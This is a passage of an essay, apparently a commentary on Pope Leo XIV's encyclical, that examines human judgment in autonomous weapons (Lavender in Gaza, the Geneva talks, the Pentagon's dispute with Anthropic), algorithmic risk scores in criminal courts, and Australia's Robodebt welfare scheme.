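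Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it goes through all five steps without further human action. Navies have had guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles for decades, and few people object, because the target is a missile and a sailor could not react in time. Weapons that do this to people are controversial. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, cites activists who say armies in a few conflict zones have already made limited use of drones that can strike targets independently.

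Other systems only propose targets and leave the approval to a person. Like the border officer who agrees with the software after half a minute, that person may have formal authority but little control in practice. Real control requires time, some information from outside the system, and freedom to refuse. An officer who sees only a name and a score cannot tell whether they are right. If the last two hundred names seemed fine and his superiors want more targets by the evening, he will probably approve the next one too. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the general tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons for doubt.

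### Twenty seconds per name

The best-known account of such approvals concerns Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence officers say they used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six of the officers for *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. They said the software rated the people of Gaza by how likely each was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90% of the time. After that, the officers said, the army let them treat Lavender's list much like an order.

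One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and mainly checked that the target was a man. He told Abraham that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Two of the officers said the army had allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

The Israeli military disputed this. It told the *Guardian*, which had early access to the officers' accounts, that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful.

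The figures come from anonymous officers and are hard for outsiders to check. The military described its rules while the officers described their daily work, so parts of both accounts could be true. The rules could require an independent examination even if officers spent 20 seconds on it. But the two sides contradict each other on whether the software predicted who was a militant.

If the officers' figures are right, one person could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. An error rate of 10% would mean some 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though not everyone on the list was attacked. Spending half an hour on each name would have taken 18,500 hours, or a month's work for about 115 officers. An army at war could probably have found that many officers. So the number of targets did not by itself force anyone to work so fast, and somebody decided that the approvals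 were not worth more time.

A 20-second approval fails Leo's criterion of time for judgment and very likely his criterion of protecting civilians. Responsibility is harder to assess because many people shared it. One officer approved the name, others accepted a 10% error rate, and more senior officers, rather than an algorithm, set the number of civilian deaths they would tolerate. If the army had picked every target by hand under the same limit, it would presumably have picked fewer targets, but each strike could still have killed as many bystanders.

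### The responsibility gap

Officers approved the targets on Lavender's list, so there were people to blame. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow considers what happens when nobody approves the targets. He starts from the premise that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for its deaths. He then imagines an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are clearly trying to surrender, and asks who committed the war crime.

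It is hard to blame the programmers if they warned the army about the system's limits, and harder if the system has since learned from experience in ways they could not predict. The commander did not order an attack on surrendering men, and the more freely the machine chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame him for its choices. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concludes that no one can fairly answer for the deaths and that it is therefore wrong to send such a weapon to war. He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for his commanders to control him fully but is not responsible for what he does.

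Many critics reply that the commander is still responsible, because deploying a weapon he cannot predict is reckless. This is convincing for a weapon with a bad record, but less so for one that has passed thousands of tests and then once mistakes a surrender for an attack. That mistake differs from a guided bomb hitting a house because its fin jammed, though a critic could call both accidents. The fin was never meant to choose a target, whereas the army gave the AI a decision that a pilot used to make and could have been court-martialled for getting wrong.

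In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested a different solution, in which a sufficiently senior person agrees in advance to take the blame for whatever the weapon does. Victims would then know whom to hold responsible, and the officer making the promise might well insist on better testing. It is doubtful whether a person becomes guilty of an act by volunteering for the blame, although we accept something similar when ministers resign over their officials' mistakes.

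The proposal also separates two objections that Leo combines. A general's signature would partly provide the identifiable chain of responsibility in no. 199, but it would not satisfy the rule in no. 198, because a general who signs in January has not judged whether to kill a particular man in June. Someone who accepts Leo's account of moral judgment should therefore oppose autonomous weapons even if lawyers close the responsibility gap.

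### Whether machines might fight more lawfully

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks autonomous weapons could eventually save civilians. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that people are bad at obeying the laws of war under fire. He argued that a robot can wait for more certainty before shooting because it doesn't have to protect its own life, as a frightened soldier does, and that it doesn't act out of rage or revenge. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops who had served in Iraq. About one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or unnecessarily damaging their property, and fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that all civilians deserve dignity and respect.

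Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", a software component that checks each attack the system is about to make against the laws of war and the army's own rules, and blocks any that break them. He thinks it only has to perform better than soldiers do, not perfectly.

If he is right, Leo's rule leads to the deaths of innocent people, which is about as serious as an objection can be. One officer in Abraham's investigation had reached a similar view from experience. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October. "The machine did it coldly", he said. "And that made it easier." But it is far from clear that making killing easier was good for the people on the list.

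Arkin's difficulty is partly technical. A governor can apply a rule only to what its sensors and classifier detect. A rule against shooting people who surrender does not protect a man waving a shirt in surrender if the software classifies him as raising a weapon. Other rules have no agreed measure. For example, the law forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage, and experienced officers can disagree in good faith about what is excessive.

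It also matters who writes the rules. A machine that obeys perfectly will carry out a permissive order, such as the reported limit of 15 or 20 civilians, as reliably as a strict one. Soldiers sometimes refuse permissive orders out of pity or disgust. Arkin counts emotions mostly as a cause of atrocities, which they often are, but they have also prevented some. His defenders can answer that a humane commander would get more reliable obedience from machines than from frightened nineteen-year-olds. That is true, but the benefit then depends on how humane the commander is.

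Arkin is predicting how well autonomous weapons would perform, and armies have not published the combat records that would test this. AI has improved a great deal since 2010, so the technical objections may well weaken. Even if they do, most of the gain he hopes for does not require autonomous weapons. An army could attach his governor to a weapon that a person fires, so that the software could block unlawful shots but the person would still make every decision to kill. This would be compatible with no. 198, where Leo wants AI systems to "establish appropriate boundaries". It would not help when a soldier has too little time to decide, which is the reason armies usually give for wanting autonomy.

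### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Pressure grew in the months before the convention's review conference in November 2026. In August the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, said that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", machines autonomously targeting humans. *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes their statement alongside Leo's 30 October address to scientists at the Vatican. In that address, Leo asked the states going to Geneva to take concrete measures to ban lethal autonomous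 weapons, according to *El papa exhorta a que adopten medidas concretas para prohibir las armas* (ABC Color, 2026), a report by the Spanish agency EFE.

Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the Vatican's diplomats then submitted a position paper at the conference. Infovaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) reports that they asked for a moratorium on autonomous weapons, a binding treaty, and a prohibition of those that select people as targets. The prohibition alone would be narrower than Leo's rule, because no. 198 covers every lethal decision. A weapon that selects tanks as targets does not select people, but it kills the crew. The treaty would presumably have to deal with such weapons.

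Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. They wanted to finish within a year, and more than 100 states favoured a new law, according to *Guardian* reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Russia objected, and an all-night session failed to change its position. Shortly before five in the morning on 21 November, the conference settled for a mandate to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on these weapons by 2028. The parties left open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

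The Associated Press report carried by ABC News says that activists accused the United States and Russia of blocking stronger language, and that both countries want more freedom to develop such weapons. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report, says that a majority favours a binding agreement but that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, are reluctant.

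Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair, because states that had only talked about these weapons now have a deadline for a text, but the consensus rule that weakened the mandate will also apply to that text. The Holy See got neither a moratorium nor a commitment to a binding treaty.

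States that want a ban could write one outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States joined neither treaty. In no. 194, Leo acknowledges the same problem with the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which he welcomes but says "risks remaining largely symbolic" without the major nuclear powers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

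The US military is meanwhile reorganising itself around these weapons. On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the country's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that its purpose is to advance autonomous and robotic capabilities across the armed services. An internal memo of 30 November, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), set deadlines for the work, with the aim of starting operations by 1 October 2027. If both timetables hold, the command will be running before the Geneva talks reach their 2028 deadline.

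"Autonomous" is a loose term that can describe even a drone that flies itself but waits for a person's approval before firing. A new command does not in itself remove that approval, but American policy does not guarantee it. A 2023 Pentagon directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is not the same as requiring a person to approve every strike.

A dispute over whether a supplier may insist on such limits reached the courts this year. Anthropic, whose co-founder Chris Olah spoke at the encyclical's launch, had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave the company three days to accept such a term, and it refused.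 On 3 March he formally determined that Claude posed a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes this chronology from the appeals court's opinion.

Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about parallel measures against Anthropic. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the government's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude but forbids it to punish the company for refusing, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

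On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the separate designation under a 2018 procurement law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at suppliers that might sabotage a product or extract data from it, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

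On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and Lin's order blocks the measures that were before her.

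Leo's criteria bear on this dispute because he holds those who design and train a system accountable for their decisions, and it is hard to hold engineers accountable for a use they cannot refuse. A presidential memo in June further reduced their power to refuse. It required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The memo has an obvious military reason, since no army wants a supplier to switch off its software during a battle.

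On the other side, Leo complains in no. 5 that private, often transnational companies now have more technological power than many governments. The Pentagon could make the same complaint. If a company's terms of service determine how a country may defend itself, unelected people have made a public decision. Anthropic's restriction agrees with no. 198 on autonomous weapons, but Leo would prefer it to come from international law.

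A contract also restrains only the company that signs it. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said that by September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's systems and expected to move the rest by the end of that month. Even if the full court rules for Anthropic, the Pentagon can buy from suppliers that accept any lawful use, and no treaty in force specifically bans autonomous weapons.

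## Risk scores in criminal courts

In his speech to the G7, Pope Francis's main example of a machine judging a person was a program that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The program predicts whether the prisoner will offend again, using categories such as the type of offence, behaviour in prison and a psychological assessment. Francis thought this sometimes risks "de facto delegating to a machine the last word concerning a person's future". He worried that the data would carry old prejudices into the prediction. He also said that human beings are always developing and are "capable of surprising us", which a machine cannot take into account.

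Leo XIV repeats the second objection in no. 102 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, using Francis's words to say that automated systems have no notion of mercy or of "the hope that people are able to change". His examples there are employment, credit, public services and reputation, not courts. But the phrase fits a parole hearing better than a loan application, and researchers have compared people with machines more thoroughly in criminal justice than in most other fields.

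### How a score is built

To build a risk score, statisticians collect the records of past defendants whom judges released and note which of them later missed a court date or were arrested again. They then work out how much weight to give each fact the court knew at the time to best predict those outcomes. The result is usually a points system. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges deciding on bail, has nine inputs: the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reports that the PSA's designers derived the weights from 750,000 past cases. They seem to have rounded the weights to whole numbers, so a clerk could add up the score by hand.

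The judge gets a printout that scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new offence, each from 1 to 6, with a flag for the risk of violence. It also lists the facts behind the scores and recommends what to do. The recommendation comes from a separate local table, in which officials have set the conditions for each level of risk. Judges in two counties could therefore see opposite recommendations for identical scores.

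Little of this is AI in the modern sense. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They also point out that these tools do not take race as an input, so Francis's remark about ethnic origin does not describe them accurately. Most do use age, however, which correlates with race in American criminal data.

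The scores are moderately accurate. Given one released defendant who went on to offend and another who did not, six pretrial tools that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss had between a 64% and 73% chance of ranking the first as riskier, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But these figures only measure how well the tools predict what the authorities recorded. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents will have more arrests on file and look more dangerous than they are.

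### The case for the machine

The best-known argument for letting algorithms decide is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared bail judges in New York City with a program they trained on the same kind of cases. They chose bail because the decision depends on predicting what the defendant will do if released, and because the law there gives judges few other aims.

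The comparison is hard because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if they had been free. But cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. Many of the people strict judges jailed therefore resembled people lenient judges released, so the researchers used the behavior of those released to estimate how similar jailed defendants would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

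"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that the program could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime, while reducing racial disparities in either case. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court, so the first figure is less dramatic than it sounds. The second is still striking, because the people jailed were awaiting trial and had not been convicted, and keeping up to two-fifths of them out of jail would have helped them more than most judges' compassion did.

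The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges paid too much attention to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk defendants facing minor charges and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, probably because it copied their general policy without their inconsistency from case to case.

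These results came from a simulation, and later work has narrowed the claim. In 2024 the economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing those judges' decisions with an algorithm's where they made such mistakes improved the results, but whether replacing every decision would help depended on how one weighs the harm of jailing people against the harm of crime.

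In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who used a risk score but often overrode it. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that lenient judges would not look worse merely for releasing more people. Overriding the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. The remaining tenth beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, but that is only about six judges, too few to support confident generalisations about what makes a good judge.

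### What judges do with a score

The studies of New York and the mid-Atlantic city reconstructed what would have happened. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers including Kosuke Imai of Harvard ran an experiment instead. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge in only some, chosen essentially at random, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reports that cases entered the experiment over 30 months between 2017 and 2019.

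*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. In each case the judge either released the defendant on a signature or demanded cash bail. Because chance determined who got a risk score, the groups with and without scores should have contained about the same share of people who would offend if released. If released defendants who offended made up a larger share of one group, the judge must have missed more of the would-be offenders in that group. The researchers could therefore compare error rates without knowing how each defendant on cash bail would have behaved if released.

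The researchers found that the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Those decisions differed from the tool's recommendation in about 30% of cases without the score and about 25% with it, so the score had some influence. But the judge required cash bail about a quarter of the time in both groups and made about as many mistakes. Following the PSA automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, because the tool recommended cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble, especially people who were not white. The team also tested Llama 3, an open language model, and it too was harsher than the judge. That result is weak evidence about today's much stronger models.

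In Wisconsin, defendants would have been worse off without a judge to overrule the PSA, but a second trial of the tool, in four Utah counties, found nearly the opposite. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 Utah cases and reports that judges were harsher than the PSA, usually demanding cash when they overruled it. When the PSA recommended release, judges still demanded cash in about 80% of cases if they had not seen the score and about 72% if they had.

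Whether the score improved decisions in Utah depends on one's values. The more weight a person gives to the burden of cash bail itself, the better the decisions made with the score look. Imai and colleagues also point out that risk scores in general predict what a defendant will do if released without bail, but not whether bail would change it. Some people will behave well either way, some will offend either way, and for some bail makes things worse. A judge who demands cash from everyone with a high score will burden all of them to deter a few.

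### The arithmetic of fairness

A different dispute, over a commercial tool called COMPAS, shows why better data would not settle what a fair score is. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high rating meant about the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of the black and white defendants who received it reoffended.

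Both were right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings follow from each other when one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending. Four quantities are involved:

- the base rate, *p*, is the share of the group that reoffends;
- the precision, *PPV*, is the share of people flagged as high-risk who reoffend;
- the miss rate, *FNR*, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag;
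- the false positive rate, *FPR*, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway.

They are related by the equation

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The correctly flagged people make up *p* × (1 − *FNR*) of the group. The ratio of wrong flags to right ones is (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV*, so multiplying by it gives the share of the group wrongly flagged. Dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

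Take two groups of 1,000 people and a tool with 60% precision and a 40% miss rate in both:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A person who will never offend again is more than twice as likely to be called dangerous if he belongs to the first group. Nobody programmed the tool to treat him differently, and it can produce this result without data on which group he is in. In the Florida data, the reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones, so any tool with equal precision for both groups would have produced some gap.

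The designers could equalize the false positive rates only by giving up equality on another measure. To lower the first group's rate to 17% at the same precision, the tool would have to miss 74% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 40% in the second group. They could instead keep the miss rate at 40% and raise the precision for the first group to about 78%, if they could find a way to predict that well. The same label would then mean different things for the two groups, and a judge who did not know this would misread it. The tool could avoid this trade-off only if both groups reoffended at the same rate or if it never flagged anyone wrongly.

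Someone has to choose which measure to equalise. Equal precision matters most to a judge who wants to rely on the label, while equal false positive rates matter most to people who would have stayed out of trouble. Whose claim is stronger depends partly on how the court uses the label. A wrong high score is a serious injustice if it sends a man to jail, but it may do him no harm if it gets him a reminder about his court date or a place in drug treatment. It also depends on why the base rates differ. If they differ because police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, equal precision builds that unfairness into the score.

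No one can rank these considerations from the data. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that moral choices begin earlier, with deciding whether to predict at all and which outcome to predict. This supports the Catholic argument that a correct calculation is not yet a moral judgment. But it gives human judges no advantage, because the equation holds for any way of sorting people into two classes, including a judge's intuition. A judge with equal precision across the two groups would have the same unequal false positive rates, and the main difference is that those rates would not be recorded.

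### Who supplies the mercy

Francis's point about surprise is partly mistaken. A precision of 60% already accounts for the four in ten flagged people who will surprise the court by staying out of trouble. The tool cannot identify those four, but the judges in the mid-Atlantic city mostly couldn't either.

His deeper objection is to what the calculation leaves out. The PSA looks only at a defendant's age and criminal record, so a man who has stopped drinking or found a job since his last conviction gets the same points as before. A different tool could count the job. Repentance is harder to record, because a defendant who knows that remorse would improve his score has a reason to fake it. Judges see some signs of repentance in person, though they too can be fooled.

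Showing mercy is different from predicting whether someone will reoffend. A merciful judge may agree that a prisoner has a 60% chance of reoffending and still send him home to his dying mother. She accepts a risk on behalf of other people because she thinks the prisoner, or his mother, should have that time together. Better data would make her estimate more accurate, but she would still have to decide whether to accept the risk.

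The law leaves judges more room for mercy in some decisions than in others. Angelova and colleagues note that bail judges in the city they studied may consider only what bears on the risk of misconduct, and may not penalize a defendant for refusing to admit guilt. That is sensible, since a person awaiting trial is legally innocent and has nothing to repent of. The objection to algorithms is therefore weakest for bail, where most of the evidence comes from, and strongest for sentencing and parole. Home confinement was a good example for Francis to use. A study that scores judges only on missed court dates and new arrests would count a deliberate act of mercy at a parole hearing as an error whenever either one followed.

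It is also unclear how much mercy judges show. The Utah judges made their first decision from a file, without a hearing, so they never saw the defendant's face or heard from his lawyer. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) discusses research suggesting that even judges who say they weigh many factors may not. In a 2001 British study, Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton found that a simple decision tree with very few cues could reproduce bail decisions. A two-factor rule best fit about three-quarters of the participants. Judges who decide this way are applying an unwritten algorithm of their own. The 2026 paper nonetheless argues for individual judgment where morally relevant facts are missing from the data, which is the situation Francis had in mind.

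The evidence from Virginia is more mixed. The state gave judges a risk score at sentencing so that they could keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges departed from its advice in favour of defendants who were young, married or employed. Leniency to the young looks much like the hope that people can change. An actuarial tool rates young people as higher risk because they reoffend more, whereas a judge may see youth as a reason to give someone another chance. But judges also departed from the advice by giving black defendants longer sentences. Taking away their discretion would have removed both the mercy and the unfairness.

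In a survey, the best judges in Angelova and colleagues' study said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The better judges also ordered counselling or treatment for addiction more often. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges detained more low-risk people in unrelated cases. Paying attention to a person's circumstances can evidently make a decision both kinder and more accurate, although only a few judges managed this.

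### Whether advice is delegation

The frequent overrides in Wisconsin and Utah suggest that many judges treat a score as advice rather than delegating the decision to it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little evidence in the research that judges rely too much on scores, and conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects.

The Virginia study is the most direct courtroom test so far of the habit of delegating that Leo predicted in September, and the prediction failed. If people get used to delegating, reliance on a score should grow over the years. Judges in Virginia changed their sentencing when the tool arrived, then drifted back as they relied on it less. The study covers only one state and one fairly crude tool, however, and a tool that was plainly right more often might win more deference. Judges are also unusual workers, with security, status and professional pride in their own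 judgment, and few have a manager who marks them down for overruling the software.

The evidence from Kentucky is more worrying. In June 2011, a new policy there recommended that judges not demand money bail from people at low or moderate risk. Judges could already see each defendant's risk level, so the recommendation gave them no new information about the defendant. Albright compared cases just above and below the cut-off, before and after the change, and estimated that the recommendation by itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. She attributes this to judges facing milder consequences for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it.

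The result was good for the defendants, many of whom did not have to find the money. But it shows that responsibility can move even when a judge signs every order. Here it moved to the people in Kentucky who had decided that moderate risk should normally mean release, not to the software that applied their policy. In Francis's terms, the score was a machine's choice, and the recommendation attached a human decision to it. A judge who deferred to the recommendation was deferring to lawmakers and officials, as judges do whenever they follow sentencing guidelines.

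Fear of blame can also push judges in the other direction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct hardly changed. Defendants whose cases came up just before an election were more likely to be detained for reasons that had nothing to do with them. Leo asks in no. 105 for responsibility "at every stage", which requires judges to be able to defend their decisions on the merits, regardless of when the next election is.

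Defendants also need to be able to challenge a score. Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced with the help of a COMPAS report, argued that this violated his right to due process. Northpointe would not reveal how the program worked, and he said the judge had relied on the risk posed by people like him rather than considering him as an individual. The state's supreme court ruled against him, reasoning that he knew which factors COMPAS considered and could check his own answers. But as *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, the court never addressed the fact that he could not find out how much each answer counted, because the company kept the weights as a trade secret. A judge who doesn't know the weights can't explain the score either. She may be free to ignore it, but if she relies on it, neither she nor the defendant can examine that part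 of her reasoning. Risk scores don't require this secrecy, since the PSA's factors and point values are public.

The strongest pressure towards delegation may come from the evidence on accuracy rather than from habit. If nine in ten judges do worse than the algorithm when they override its score, a legislature has a reason to stop them, and Angelova and colleagues ask how to constrain the least skilled. A rule against overrides would delegate the decision to the algorithm, whose score is now only advice. It would also bind the tenth of judges who do better than the algorithm, unless the court could identify them. Another option the researchers suggest is to teach the other judges to consider what the best ones do, such as whether a defendant can pay the bail they set. That would fit Leo's teaching much better, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

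## Welfare payments, jobs and credit

Judges can ignore a risk score, and in Wisconsin and Utah they often did. People who apply for a benefit, a job or a loan may never reach anyone who can overrule the system. In no. 102 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV warns that people risk fully delegating such decisions, along with those about a person's reputation, to automated systems.

In nos. 103 to 105, Leo says that a refusal by software has a "veneer of neutrality and objectivity", which he thinks makes it hard to object, so that injustice goes unnoticed. He considers the loss of political responsibility more serious than the loss of empathy for the people excluded, which a machine can simulate. He describes mercy and forgiveness as "real political actions". A benefits agency performs one when it writes off a debt because collecting it would ruin a family.

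In no. 104 Leo says these systems are not neutral, because a tool embodies priorities in what it measures, what it ignores and how it sorts people. If a system excludes people without any possibility of appeal, he says, its design already contradicts human dignity, so nobody should call it a mere tool that officials need only use well. In no. 105 he demands that someone answer for each decision, which includes monitoring it and, when necessary, challenging it.

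These claims are about institutions more than about any one person's conscience. An Australian royal commission documented one case in enough detail to test them.

### Robodebt

Australia pays income support fortnightly. Recipients report their earnings for each fortnight, and the payment falls as earnings rise, so that people get help when they need it. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began using a new method, which became publicly known as Robodebt, to find people who had under-reported their earnings. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department took the pay that an employer had declared to the tax office, often for a whole financial year, and divided it equally among the fortnights. It then asked recipients to explain any discrepancy. If they did not reply or could not disprove the figures, the system treated the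 average as their real income and raised a debt.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13, when she earns nothing. She reports all this correctly. Her total earnings of A$26,000, divided by 26, average A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

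| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | none claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | A$50 |

On the averaged figures, she was overpaid by A$450 on 13 occasions, a total of A$5,850. The department also added a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to A$6,435. In fact, she owes nothing. The errors do not cancel out over the year because she claimed no benefit in the months when the average understates her income.

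Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. An expert who reported to the royal commission wrote in The Conversation that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to earn so steadily. Steady earnings are especially unlikely for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

Dividing by 26 does not require AI, and IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun as saying that Robodebt "was not technically an AI system". It was still delegation, because compliance officers had previously judged whether a debt existed. They had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer would read the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of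 files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

Recipients now had to prove what they had earned as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and some letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that averaging would decide most cases. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

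Officials had known about the legal problem since late 2014, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. It was part of a package that ministers expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

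By January 2017 the press had published many stories about false debts, including an account of a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and reported in April that the debts the system raised were accurate given the available information, and ministers used his report to answer their critics. Some recipients appealed to a tribunal and won because an average could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the decisions, which the tribunal did not publish. The government stopped raising debts solely from averages only in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that averages could not establish a debt.

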